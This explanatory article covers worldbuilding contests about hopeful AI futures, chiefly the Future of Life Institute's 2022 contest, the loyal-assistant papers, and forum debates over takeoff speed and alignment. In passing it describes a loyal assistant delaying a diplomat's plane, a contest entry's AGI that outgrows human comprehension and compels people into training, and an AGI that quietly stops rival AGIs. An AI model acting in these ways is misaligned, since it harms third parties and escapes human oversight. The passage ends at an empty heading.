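# Contests and prizes for imagining good futures with AI

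## What a worldbuilding contest is and why anyone pays for one

In a worldbuilding contest, people invent detailed fictional worlds, each with its own history, institutions and technology, and judges give prizes to the best. Since 2022 several organisations have run these or similar contests about futures in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) exists and life is good. The most elaborate came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from powerful technologies since 2014. It offered up to $100,000 for histories of the world to 2045, and 144 teams from 44 countries entered, according to its *Worldbuilding competition* page. Later sponsors have spent more. The 2026 Future Vision XPRIZE offers $3.5 million in prizes for optimistic films.

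### A craft from fiction

Novelists and film studios build worlds as settings for their stories. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, used Star Wars as an example in the institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In that galaxy, faster-than-light travel is easy and AI is apparently very hard, because the robots never get past human level. The planets, politics and spaceship designs all have to fit rules like these. Viewers learn the rules without being told them, and would notice if something from Star Trek appeared.

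Zaidi (2019), in *Worldbuilding in Science Fiction, Foresight and Design*, uses "coherence" to mean that a world is logically consistent with itself. Zaidi also draws on the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's point that writers make an invented world believable by piling up exact, factual detail, since the world consists only of words. Professional planners write scenarios about the future, but critics complain that many of these describe a future without explaining how it came about. They also have few people in them, so a scenario might mention an AI companion without showing somebody falling in love with it, as a novelist would.

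Film-makers sometimes bring in experts, as Steven Spielberg did for *Minority Report*, which is set in Washington in 2054. /Film's *What Went Down At Steven Spielberg's "Idea Summit"* recounts how in 1999 he gathered science and technology thinkers in a Santa Monica hotel for two days to work out what the city might look like. People from Washington objected that nobody may build higher than the Capitol there, and that this would still be true in 50 years. So the production designer, Alex McDowell, moved the towers across the Potomac River. This is worldbuilding at its best, because a dull fact about planning law produced a more interesting city. But in entertainment the story takes priority. Joel Garreau, then a Washington Post reporter, says in Giant Freakin Robot's *How Steven Spielberg Created A Realistic Future In Minority Report* that the film had towers because it needed them for the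 chase scenes.

McDowell has since used the method outside film. He founded a worldbuilding laboratory at the University of Southern California and designs story worlds for industries and institutions, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Alex McDowell, RDI*. In one project that Zaidi describes, members of an impoverished Bedouin tribe in Saudi Arabia imagined their own settlement ten years in the future, including its housing and crops. McDowell reports that they are now putting the ideas into practice.

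### Aiming it at our own future

The 2022 contest did something similar on the scale of the planet. Entrants had to start from the real present and write their way to 2045. Aguirre gave an example on the Future of Life Institute podcast that shows what this adds to ordinary speculation. The prediction that cars will drive themselves in 2045 is hard to disagree with and gives people nothing to act on. But a writer describing one person's day, in which that person gets into a self-driving car after an evening of drinking, has to settle at least some of the details, such as who owns the car, whether it matters that the passenger is drunk, and whether the car spies on the passenger or the cabin is private. Each answer is a small piece of law or business practice that the rest of the imagined world has to accommodate.

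Four terms recur in these contests. Anna Yelizarova, who presented the contest with Aguirre, defined *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as AI at least as good as a human at every task. This is a higher bar than the institute set in 2019, when it used the term for systems that reason flexibly across many domains at varying levels of skill. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend, and anyone imagining a happy world with AGI needs to explain how people managed that. A *plausible* world is believable and consistent with what is known, though it need not be the most likely outcome. An *aspirational* world is one that people would want to live in.

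An entry, or worldbuild, therefore differs from a forecast. Forecasters attach probabilities to events and are scored on whether the events happen. A worldbuild would do badly by that standard. A full timeline for the 2022 contest had two events for each of 23 years, and even if each of those 46 events independently had a 90% chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening would be under 1%. A worldbuild needs this detail to be useful, but the detail also makes it almost certainly false as a whole. A worldbuild also differs from an entry for an essay prize, where judges reward the argument for a thesis and the writer can leave out whatever the thesis doesn't need. An essayist who wants a treaty on AI can ignore schools and hospitals, while a worldbuilder has to say something about how people live under the treaty. But the worldbuilder can simply write that the treaty worked, which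 no essay judge would accept.

That freedom worried one commenter on the contest's launch post, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. If someone had asked for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020, writers would have made the virus less infectious and the masks and vaccines better than they turned out to be, and a government that relied on those stories would have planned badly. The commenter feared that writers would do the same with AI, for example by assuming that alignment is easy because that makes a good ending simpler to reach. The commenter proposed keeping such facts realistic and letting writers choose only what people do, however difficult. The problem is serious if winning worlds are to be used as plans, but much smaller if the aim is to find out what people hope for.

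### The organisers' case for hopeful worlds

The institute wanted both. Its starting premise is that media depictions of the future are, in its words, ["overwhelmingly dystopian"]. Max Tegmark, another co-founder, had complained about Hollywood on the same grounds in 2019, calling its habit a bad strategy for reaching a good future. Film people have made the complaint too. Peter Schwartz, who worked with Spielberg on *Minority Report*, recalls in Project Hieroglyph's *Inside Minority Report's "Idea Summit," Visionaries Saw the Future* (2012) that the only images of the future anyone cited back then were *Blade Runner* and *2001*, and that they wanted to replace this "very dark vision". (The film they made is about police who arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.)

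The institute gives no count of films or novels to support its premise, though it may well be right about the numbers. Yelizarova went further, stating a belief that watching and reading mostly dystopias leaves people less willing to work for something better. Only experiments on readers and viewers can settle whether it does.

Aguirre's own argument depends less on the films than on the value of having goals. People who have goals for their work and families live differently from people who go through the motions, and Aguirre thinks the same is true of societies, which have lately let technology and markets carry them along. He doesn't expect the world of 2045 to match anybody's design, but he claims that a society with a goal will get closer to it than a society without one, and can see what it would have to start doing now. Avoiding catastrophe is not enough of a goal. A parent who thinks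 only about what could kill the children will protect them but miss their opportunities. Yelizarova added that hopeful worlds are harder to write, since the author must have some answer to the problems that a dystopia can leave unsolved.

The argument's weak point is its comparison of a society to a person. A person who picks a goal can act on it, but a society first has to agree on one, and Yelizarova conceded that agreeing on a desirable future would be a huge challenge. The institute said it was not pushing any particular future and wanted to hear many. That is a reasonable way to run a contest, but it doesn't settle who would steer society, or towards which of the worlds.

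The Future of Life Institute also had more practical reasons to pay for a contest. In the launch post, it said it hoped to find collaborators outside its usual circles, especially artists and writers, and to improve its own messaging. Messaging is difficult for an organisation that warns of disasters, because vivid pictures of danger can make people react to the mere possibility of harm, regardless of its probability, and turn against a technology altogether. The usual advice is to pair the warning with something positive, but the institute admitted that it had few positive things to say about AGI. A contest is a cheap way to collect some. The 144 teams had 352 members, so even the full prize money came to less than $300 per person.

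The remaining reason was to find policy ideas. Entrants would have to explain, for instance, how their worlds had avoided an AI arms race, and some of the answers might be worth pursuing in reality. The institute said that several of its policy initiatives, which it did not name, were "born" at an earlier worldbuilding event.

### The 2019 summit and the loyal assistant

That event was the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a four-day meeting in March 2019 at a retreat centre in Scotts Valley, California. Aguirre organised it with the technology entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey and two others. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, described it as an experiment but did not specify what would count as failure. The stated aim was to test whether a mixed group could develop a shared, concrete and realistic vision of a good future with AI, one that could inform policy,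 industry and research.

Participants started from a description of the world that the organisers sent out beforehand, the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019). In it, AGI exists under human control in three blocs centred on the US, Europe and China. The world economy has grown tenfold, and AI companies pay part of their largest profits into a "Windfall Trust" in which every person on Earth holds one share. But automation has put people out of work, and AI-assisted attacks have killed people.

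*AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) planned for small groups to start by inventing a character and narrating that character's day. The next morning, each group would work out what one system, such as healthcare or education, would look like and how it had got there, and then everyone would merge the results into one timeline. Red teams would then attack the imagined world and blue teams would defend it. On the third day, participants would pursue goals inside the world, as in a role-playing game, and then pitch projects for bringing it about. The plan allowed for about 15 groups of five to seven, which would take at least 75 people, but Aguirre remembers 40 to 50, so the real exercise was probably smaller than planned.

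Aguirre's main example of what came out of the exercise is the fiduciary AI assistant. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put a client's interests first, as a lawyer must. The company behind a digital assistant may earn money by steering users towards particular products, even though most people would assume that the assistant puts their interests first. Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the idea of giving assistants a duty of loyalty came "just out of that worldbuilding exercise" and had led to two published papers.

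The idea of the fiduciary assistant may well have come from worldbuilding, but from the organisers' preparation; the weekend's group exercises can at most have developed it. The Future of Life Institute had already defined the assistant in the description it sent out before anyone arrived, including how it should handle a request to commit an obvious crime (refuse and dissuade, but don't report the owner). In the fictional timeline, a company introduces the concept in 2029 and the EU and US adopt standards in 2032. The idea also had a real-world predecessor, a proposal to regulate large technology companies as "information fiduciaries", which the first of the papers acknowledges.

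Aguirre, Dempsey and two colleagues wrote both papers. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), they call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put the user first. They doubt that disclosure alone would be enough, because companies would bury it in terms of use that nobody reads. They look instead at how the provider gets paid. A provider has a reason to distort the assistant's behaviour if revenue depends on what the assistant does, but not if people pay for it by subscription or as part of a phone.

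Aguirre and colleagues also address a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised. In his example, a user has promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His perfectly loyal assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that real loyalty includes the user's own regard for other people, so the assistant should hold back where its user would. They concede that this doesn't solve the problem for users who have no such regard.

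The follow-up, *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), extends the question to AI advisers, doctors and therapists, and discusses where governments should require loyalty as well as encourage it. It became a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in 2022.

The question has become more pressing now that AI agents shop and book travel for people. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), argues that US law should impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy such agents. It puts the duty on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. As of August 2026 Congress had passed no such law, though Senator Mark Warner had circulated a draft bill that would bar agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. The brief bases its case on the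 existing law of agency and doesn't use a fictional world. Aguirre doubts that his own group would have thought along these lines without one, and that may be true of them in 2019, when AI assistants could do little more than play music and set reminders.

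## The rules and judging of the 2022 Future of Life Institute contest

The public contest opened on 1 January 2022, and entries were due by 15 April. Its setting resembled that of the 2019 summit, as Aguirre acknowledged on the Future of Life Institute podcast. In both, the year was 2045, AGI existed, and the US, Europe and China were the main powers. In 2019 the organisers had also written that world's history, down to the year in which a company introduced the loyal assistant. In 2022 they instead gave entrants seven short statements about 2045 and left them to work out how the world had got there.

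The Future of Life Institute's launch post listed four goals for the contest: more positive thinking about the future, ideas for policies and projects, new collaborators and better messaging. One winner was unlikely to be ideal for all four. The most useful entry for policy work would explain convincingly how countries avoided an arms race, even if few people would enjoy reading it. For messaging, the institute needed a world that people would want to live in. It therefore asked every entrant for both the policy and the story, which meant a lot of work.

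### Seven facts about 2045

Every world had to be consistent with the same seven ground rules. Aguirre and Yelizarova went through them on the podcast.

| Ground rule | Why the organisers chose it |
|---|---|
| The year is 2045. | Most people alive in 2022 could still be alive, so it is easy to imagine. In a more distant year, writers could reinvent almost everything. |
| AGI has existed for at least five years. | AI is a main concern of the institute, and the organisers wanted it to be the big change in the world. |
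| Technology is advancing rapidly and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. | People who know about some other field can write about what AI does to it. |
| The US, the EU and China have managed a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. | This is close to the present. It excludes both a single world government and a world of countless small powers. |
| India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players. | Aguirre gave no separate reason. The rule keeps world politics recognisable while letting these regions advance. |
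| Despite ongoing challenges, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. | The organisers wanted to be a little conservative and a little positive. |
| The world is not dystopian and the future is looking bright. | The contest was a search for worlds to aspire to. |

Under these rules, AGI arrives by 2040 at the latest. If an entrant chose 2040, the timeline left 18 years for people to invent AGI and five for them to get used to it.

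Several of the other rules were meant to change as little else as possible. One of the organisers, replying to critics under the Future of Life Institute's launch post, called this "varying one thing at a time" and wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". If an imagined world has AGI, a nuclear war and a world government, readers can't easily tell which of them caused what.

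AGI, however, is an enormous change. Aguirre pointed out that it would replace intellectual as well as physical labour, so machines could do most jobs and productivity would soar. He acknowledged some tension between this and a world that still has its familiar powers, and he made resolving it part of the entrants' task. Several commenters on the launch post thought nobody could, because AGI would upset the balance of power well within five years.

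On 21 January the institute added a note to the post, explaining that it had chosen the rules to make entrants concentrate on exactly how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. The rules took peace in 2045 as given, and entrants were judged on how they explained reaching it. That is a sensible way to collect ideas, but nobody can learn from the entries how likely a good outcome is, because the rules excluded worlds that ended badly. The organiser who replied to critics described the contest as the first step in a bigger programme that would try other sets of assumptions.

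### What entrants had to submit

An entry had four parts: a timeline, two short stories, answers to a list of prompts, and a piece of art, video or music. The institute asked for the parts to fit together. For example, a story might mention an institution that the entrant had explained in answer to a prompt.

The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for each year. Yelizarova's examples of events were countries forming an international agreement and somebody creating an institution. A data point is a number, such as a change in GDP or life expectancy. The institute treated 23 years as a full timeline, which makes at least 69 items, but 2022 to 2045 is 24 years counting both ends, which makes at least 72. Shorter timelines put an entry at a disadvantage, and those covering fewer than ten years faced disqualification.

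Filling in every year is tedious, but it makes a writer put events in order. Imagining a treaty on AGI is easier than deciding whether countries signed it before or after somebody built AGI, and what had happened the year before to make them want it.

Each story was 750 to 1,000 words long and described a day in the life of someone in 2045. The two stories could follow the same person or different people. The media piece had to be made after the contest opened, and videos and music could be no longer than five minutes.

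Some potential entrants disliked the media requirement. In comments on the launch post, one who felt confident only as a writer called the prospect of making other media embarrassing, and another planned to keep prompting an AI image generator until it produced something decent. A third suggested that the institute hire one illustrator for all the worlds, as publishers do for short story collections. Others defended the requirement, arguing that most people are not drawn in by text alone. It also gave writers a reason to team up with artists, whom the institute was keen to meet.

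### The prompts

The launch post had 14 prompts. They did much to make the worlds complete, since entrants could not skip the hard subjects. Most answers had to be under 250 words, which left room to describe a mechanism but little room to argue for it.

Two of the prompts are about the AI systems. Entrants had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far", and say whether it had one system much more powerful than the rest, a few, or many of similar ability. The two answers depend on each other. If one system dominates, people need to get alignment right only once, but whoever controls that system has enormous power. Having many systems spreads power more widely, but the entrant then has to explain what happens when one goes wrong.

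Entrants also had to explain how their world had avoided AI arms races and wars, and which changes in how countries govern new technologies had mattered. They had up to 500 words, twice the usual limit, to describe who held national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and how AI had changed that.

The institute asked for numbers on inequality. One prompt asked whether wealth was more or less equal than in 2022, and by how much, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Another asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. Asking for figures made it difficult for writers to describe a fair society only in warm, general terms.

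The two prompts on human rights were perhaps the cleverest, because they made even entrants who had planned a perfect world think about what people had given up for it. Entrants explained which rights in the UN declaration people in the US enjoyed more fully in their imagined future than in 2022, and which less fully, then did the same for a second country of their choice.

Four more prompts asked entrants to describe a major problem that AI had solved, a sector that it had transformed, a new social institution, and an important new technology other than AI. The last prompt was about how people find fulfilment in a world where machines can do most jobs.

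The institute seems to have revised the list before the deadline. David Wood's entry, which he later published on his blog, answers 13 questions. His copy of the prompt about arms races covers those "regarding AI/AGI or otherwise", and *Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, from another entry, has the same wording. The change closed a loophole in the original prompt, which did not ask about wars unrelated to AI.

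Under the limits in the launch post, a full entry could have nearly 6,000 words of stories and answers, plus the timeline and the media piece.

### Checking one world against itself

Wood's entry shows how the parts of a submission can be checked against each other. In the story *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (Wood, 2022), Asimov, a young man, spends the day in compulsory training with an AGI tutor. Everyone aged ten or over attends 72 days a year. People who do worse than expected gradually lose privileges, so they travel more slowly and their food is slightly less tasty. In the evening Asimov's partner Angela, who is 85, suggests having a baby. Her menopause reversal is complete, and she assures him that artificial wombs are now completely reliable.

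The timeline, which Wood posted on the blog dw2 as *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (2022), supports most of this. It lists both the training and menopause reversal under 2039. But it dates the first human birth from an artificial womb to 2044, so Angela is vouching for a technology with about a year's record. A reader would notice this problem only by comparing the story with the timeline.

Wood's entry has a more serious gap between its timeline and its answers to the prompts. Wood says his world avoided arms races through an agreement on global monitoring, in which independent AIs with narrow abilities watch for weapons of mass destruction. On his timeline, the monitoring starts in 2032 in the "D40", a growing club of democracies. But in another answer, China hesitates over multi-party politics until the mid-2030s. China, one of the countries that an answer about arms races most needs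 to cover, was therefore presumably outside the club when the monitoring began.

The data points can be read in the same way. On Wood's timeline, the share of working-age Americans who neither have nor want a job rises from 38% in 2024 to 96% in 2040. This fits the answer on inequality, in which voters come to support redistribution as work disappears. Violent deaths worldwide fall from 590,000 in 2022 to 59 in 2045, which is harder to believe, and a sceptical reader will go back through the events to look for a cause. Those events include a terrorist group releasing an engineered virus in 2024 and a missile exchange between the two Koreas in 2027. Whether these break the ground rule about wars and catastrophes depends on what counts as "major".

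Asimov's day also makes the answer on safety less reassuring. Wood explains there that a shared sense of danger united even enemies behind a set of principles for steering technology. But by 2038 the AGI has improved itself far beyond human comprehension, and the next year it has everyone over ten in training. Readers may fairly ask whether people control the AGI or it controls them, and whether people would aspire to live in a world where poor results lead to a worse dinner, even though Asimov himself loves the training. The prompts alone would not have brought this out, because few entrants would volunteer it when asked about safety.

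### How the judges chose

The 144 teams that entered had an average of 2.4 members. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) had invited writers, economists, scientists, film-makers, students and science fiction enthusiasts, and the organisers offered workshops and an online forum where people could find team-mates. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, wrote of "hundreds of applications", which may include entries that people started but never finished, since one finalist's world is numbered 429.

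Worlds had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. To be plausible, a world had to be internally consistent, according to the Future of Life Institute's contest page. Aguirre added on the podcast that it should obey the laws of physics and have technology that could exist by 2045. This test is quite permissive, because an internally consistent world can still be very unlikely.

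An aspirational world was supposed to be somewhere people would want to live. Yelizarova set a lower standard in an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which technology24foryou reposted as *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), saying that the institute was not pushing utopia and just wanted futures that are not dystopian, so that people have something to work toward. The difference matters for judging because many worlds that are not dystopian are still not places where a reader would choose to live.

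The institute did not give scoring weights or name the judges in the launch post, on the podcast or in its newsletters. Entrants who relied on these sources could not tell how far a beautiful film would make up for a thin answer on AI safety. The commenter who had used COVID to warn against wishful thinking suggested that the judges reward realism about things nobody can change, such as how hard alignment is, and mark down anyone "playing on easy mode". An organiser agreed that worlds are more interesting when they turn out well because of people's actions rather than luck, and promised to think about adjusting the rules, but the seven ground rules did not change.

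Some evidence suggests that the judges were lenient on this point. Jackson Wagner, one of the finalists, wrote on the launch post after the shortlist came out that many contestants didn't seem to realise that alignment was difficult. Wagner also found many of the stories surprisingly gloomy, full of giant corporations and climate crisis. This is a rival's opinion, but it suggests that a world could reach the final without being very strong on either of the contest's two main criteria.

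According to *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), all applications would get a first review, and the best would go to the panel of judges. The panel had a month to choose 20 finalists, about one entry in seven. The institute then published the finalists' worlds online, and for a month anybody could read them, vote and leave comments. After that, the judges were to rank the finalists, taking the public's views into account.

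There were 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists, so the public could do little to decide who won a prize, although it could affect whether that prize was $1,000 or $20,000. The institute did not commit to giving the public vote a fixed weight. The voters were also not representative of the public, because they were people who had heard about the contest and were willing to read long entries. Contestants had invited some of them. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner asked readers of an online forum to send in feedback and recommended four worlds, including Wagner's own. The published rules did not forbid this, and Wagner was open about it, but it makes the feedback poor evidence of what people in general want from the future.

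The institute had planned to name the winners on 15 June but was about two weeks late. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, some of whose researchers shared in a second prize, reported the results on 30 June in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The institute's newsletter did so on 1 July.

### What the prizes were worth

The institute advertised a purse of "$100,000+", but its listed prizes add up to at most $70,000. The difference comes from a bonus that grew with team size, so that a team of five received double. Aguirre explained that making a team split an ordinary prize would discourage people from working together.

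| Prize | Number | Single entrant | Team of five | Each member of that team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $4,000 | up to $800 |

The judges could award the discretionary prizes for anything they liked, such as an excellent film in an entry that did not otherwise win. IEEE Spectrum reported a total purse of up to $140,000. That is twice $70,000, so it is what the institute would pay if every prize, including the discretionary ones, went to a team of five.

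The advertised figure lies between the two totals. Aguirre gave the size of the bonus only for a team of five. If the bonus rose by the same amount for each extra member, and the winning teams were of average size for the contest, the full set of prizes would have cost about $95,000. The organisers announced their figure before they knew how big the teams would be, but a similar guess about team size would explain it.

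Even with the bonus for teams, a winner earned more by entering alone. A single entrant who came first would get $20,000, while each member of a five-person team would get $8,000. On money alone, joining four other people was worthwhile only if it made winning at least two and a half times as likely, or five times as likely without the bonus. A good team may well have improved its chances that much, since an entry needed a history of the next two decades, policy ideas, fiction and a film or picture. Each member also had less work to do. But the first prize and the two second prizes made up two-thirds of the ranked prize money, and members of a five-person team among the last ten prize-winners received only $400 each.

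## The dispute over whether the contest's assumptions fit together

Less than three weeks after the contest opened, commenters on the Future of Life Institute's launch post were arguing about whether anyone could write an honest entry. The post was on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users have thought for years about the dangers of AI. Some thought the ground rules contradicted each other. Others expected writers to portray alignment as too easy, and one called the project lying. Aguirre answered for the institute, but Jackson Wagner, who had no connection with it and later became a finalist, wrote the longest defence.

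### Five years of AGI and the same great powers

One of the first critics expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI. The critic thought this would bring a technological singularity, in which progress becomes too fast for anyone to predict what the world will look like afterwards. Five years after AGI, the critic argued, power would probably be more concentrated, and even if it wasn't, the world would be less ordinary than the rules required. The critic concluded that no story could both follow the rules and be plausible. Another commenter worried that stories set in the world the rules required would teach readers false assumptions.

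Aguirre admitted that the rules were a bit conservative about what AGI could do. But he pointed out that nobody can be sure that takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be fast. Forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site he co-founded, then put the chance that takeoff would last more than five years at about 20%. One commenter dismissed the figure, arguing that people who expect a singularity have little reason to care about their forecasting score after it. Aguirre replied that most of the site's top forecasters knew the arguments well. Even if he was right to trust the figure, it implied about an 80% chance that takeoff would be over within five years of AGI, which made the contest's scenario one of the less likely ones by the organisers' own evidence.

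Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to make the rules work. Because the launch post did not define AGI, entrants could use the term for whatever AI existed seven years before the singularity and set their stories two years before it.

This did not satisfy Czynski, the contest's harshest critic (*All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*). Czynski thought that an AGI able to improve itself would take off within months, probably weeks, and transform every sector at once, and that the rules therefore described "no takeoff at all". Czynski urged entrants to break the rules and write about a world that could happen.

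Shah replied that in a slow takeoff, more than six years could separate AGI from the singularity, and the rules required only five. On an influential definition of slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the rate at the time. AI that could cause this would be very powerful, so Shah proposed to count it as AGI. If growth reaches 9% halfway through the eight-year doubling, four years of that doubling remain, and the two-year doubling takes another two. The economy starts to double every six months only after that, and the singularity comes later still.

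The sum is right, so the rules do not contradict each other. But if AGI arrives in 2040, the two-year doubling begins in 2044, and in 2045 the world economy is growing by about 41% a year. If the US, the EU or China had entered that phase a year before the other two, its economy would have gained about 30% on theirs in that year. The balance of power might survive this, but an entrant would have to explain how. Czynski similarly replied that even growth at Shah's slower rate would cause massive disruption.

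Shah also needed a loose definition of AGI. Yelizarova gave a stricter one a few weeks later on the Future of Life Institute podcast. AI that matched humans at every task would probably push growth well past 9%, which would shorten the gap.

Wagner also suggested a solution in which people choose to hold back technology that could move faster. Someone with a perfectly aligned superintelligence could ask it for 15% growth a year for 30 years and no big wars. Wagner thought this would feel to most people like AI transforming the economy sector by sector. Czynski answered that growth on this scale would upset world politics anyway, and that a second or third developer would soon build an AGI without that restraint. Another commenter, Robert Kralisch, thought the first AGI could quietly stop the others.

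Kralisch may be right, but an AGI that can do this is more powerful than any government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also criticized the rules, asked whether the institute would accept a world like that. In his example, the AGI has all the real power but follows people's wishes. People want the old powers to matter, so the AGI leaves many decisions to those powers. Wagner thought this was just the sort of work the institute wanted, and Aguirre, who said he spoke for the institute "at least somewhat", agreed with most of what Wagner wrote.

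This much freedom makes the rules easy to satisfy. One commenter who planned to enter expected AGI to appear abruptly and be very hard to control, but still found the five-year gap "kind of trivial" to explain. The critics also applied a stricter test than the institute did. When one of them called a world without power upsets implausible, someone disagreed, if "implausible" meant a chance below 5%. Entries had to be believable rather than probable, so a world with a 5% chance could qualify.

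Still, nearly every solution in the thread involves something that holds AI back. The technology improves slowly, it gets stuck near human level, or somebody with overwhelming power restrains it. (Wagner also mentioned a world that looks fine in 2045 but is heading for disaster in 2050, and expected the judges to mark it down.) The critics were wrong that the rules were impossible to follow, but they had found the question that mattered most to an entry's plausibility, which was what slows AI down after AGI. None of the 14 prompts covered it directly.

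### Playing on easy mode

Kokotajlo, who posted as kokotajlod, was also the commenter who compared the contest to asking for hopeful stories about COVID in January 2020. He worried that writers would reach the happy ending by making convenient assumptions about facts that nobody can do much about. His examples were the difficulty of alignment, the speed of takeoff, and the likelihood of warning shots, which are smaller accidents that alert people before a catastrophe. He did not object to asking for a good future, or even to stories more optimistic than the odds justified.

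Kokotajlo used lockdowns to show how this could do harm. In the hopeful stories, the virus spreads slowly and people comply, so a fairly mild lockdown is enough. A government that relied on the stories would order a similar one. Against the real virus, that lockdown might be harsh enough to damage the economy and people's mental health but too weak to control infections and save many lives.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard or extremely hard. If it is easy, a few months of testing before each release may be enough, so companies in the stories do that. A government that copied this practice would have a good policy in one case out of three. In the other two, dangerous systems might pass the tests, and people would trust them more for having passed.

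Picking winners could add to the problem. Even if entrants had split evenly among the three cases, the worlds with easy alignment would probably have been the most pleasant, since their inhabitants had given up less to stay safe. The judges were looking for worlds that people would want to live in. They also wanted plausible worlds, but nobody could say with confidence which case was realistic.

Kokotajlo proposed requiring writers to keep the facts realistic while letting them choose people's actions freely. Those actions could be extremely difficult, because people can still usefully aim for something difficult, whereas they can't make a virus less infectious by aiming for it. He wanted the organisers to explain the problem to entrants, but later added that it was much more important to warn the people who would learn from the contest. He thought anyone inspired to work towards one of the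 worlds should first check whether its author had assumed unrealistically favourable facts.

Neither Aguirre nor Wagner really disputed this, and Wagner expected the contest to push writers into saying that alignment had "turned out to be surprisingly easy". After reaching the final, Wagner admitted that the entry made things too easy in a different way. People in its world adopt prediction markets and other new institutions almost without effort, although in reality this would take many people working hard and would still be unlikely to succeed. Kokotajlo's standard permits this, since adopting an institution is something people can do. But a reader who wants to use the entry as a plan would need to know which steps require the hard work.

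Kokotajlo's objection succeeds as a warning about policy, but his remedy would have been difficult to apply. In January 2020 nobody knew exactly how infectious the virus was, and in 2022 nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so the judges would have been marking entrants against their own guesses. The speed of takeoff is also partly under human control if governments can slow development. It might have been simpler to add another prompt asking what would happen in the entrant's world if alignment proved much harder than the entrant had assumed. An entry whose institutions still coped would be worth reading for policymakers.

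The Future of Life Institute kept its looser standard. On its page about the competition, it says that the freedom to choose improbable scenarios let the worlds be as hopeful as possible. It hoped to learn from them which worlds are desirable and "potentially how to get to" a better one. That freedom helps with the first aim, but it makes the second harder if writers use it to change facts that policymakers can't.

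### Whether a good future would frighten us

Kokotajlo wanted better stories, but Czynski thought it was harmful to choose real projects based on any fiction. A treaty in a story works because the writer decides it does. This isn't evidence that it would work in reality, but a reader may well finish the story with more faith in treaties.

This is true, but people can take an idea from a story without treating the story as evidence. Aguirre and his colleagues had put the loyal AI assistant in a fictional history, but in their papers they argued for it from real conflicts of interest, which anybody can check. Czynski's warning applies to people who don't support their ideas with real evidence. It matters more for large claims, because researchers can test a loyal assistant on a few thousand users but can't run a trial of a treaty between the great powers.

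Czynski also objected that the rules forced every world to look normal. For Czynski, any truly good outcome would be frightening, so an institute that advertised a familiar one would be lying to the public and might deceive itself. The idea that a good future would be frightening comes from *Eutopia is Scary* (Yudkowsky, 2009), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a good future to have the same effect on us. He thinks writers have failed to create attractive utopias because they try to make them comforting and safe, which makes them dull.

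Yudkowsky tried to do better by inventing a good world in which he would feel out of place. He included any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. For example, he loves the idea of science as public knowledge, so he got rid of textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, like giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he began to find the world seductive and to wonder whether textbooks do take the fun out of science.

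The essay gives Czynski only limited support. Yudkowsky warns that very few of the things that would disturb us are improvements, and says it is a mistake to think an idea is right because it shocks people. He was recommending a way to write fiction and didn't think anyone could plan the real future by asking what would scare them. Franklin's journey also covers more than 200 years, while the contest covered 23. Wagner made much the same point in the thread, adding that people who had solved alignment would probably want to approach a very strange future slowly, to enjoy the improvements and get used to them. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction between 2045 and the far future.

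Czynski did not, because AGI might pack centuries of change into a few years. But then the strangeness of a good 2045 depends on the speed of takeoff, and Franklin can't help anyone estimate that. In any case, the rules allowed strange futures, and many readers would find the AGI's compulsory training in Wood's entry frightening.

Wagner also asked what people should do if a good future can't be described attractively. They could keep quiet about where they were taking humanity, make up something pleasant and false, or dwell on the strangeness until the public refused to go. Wagner thought all three immoral and preferred an imperfect description. It would be accurate to tell the American founders that people today sit in front of machines all day and eat factory food out of packets, but they would get the wrong impression of whether life had improved. Czynski replied that no law of nature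 guarantees that our language can make a good future sound appealing. That may be true of a future in which people have become something more than human, but it is a weak reason not to try to describe 2045, when many of the people who read the entries will still be alive.

### Aiming for an unlikely world

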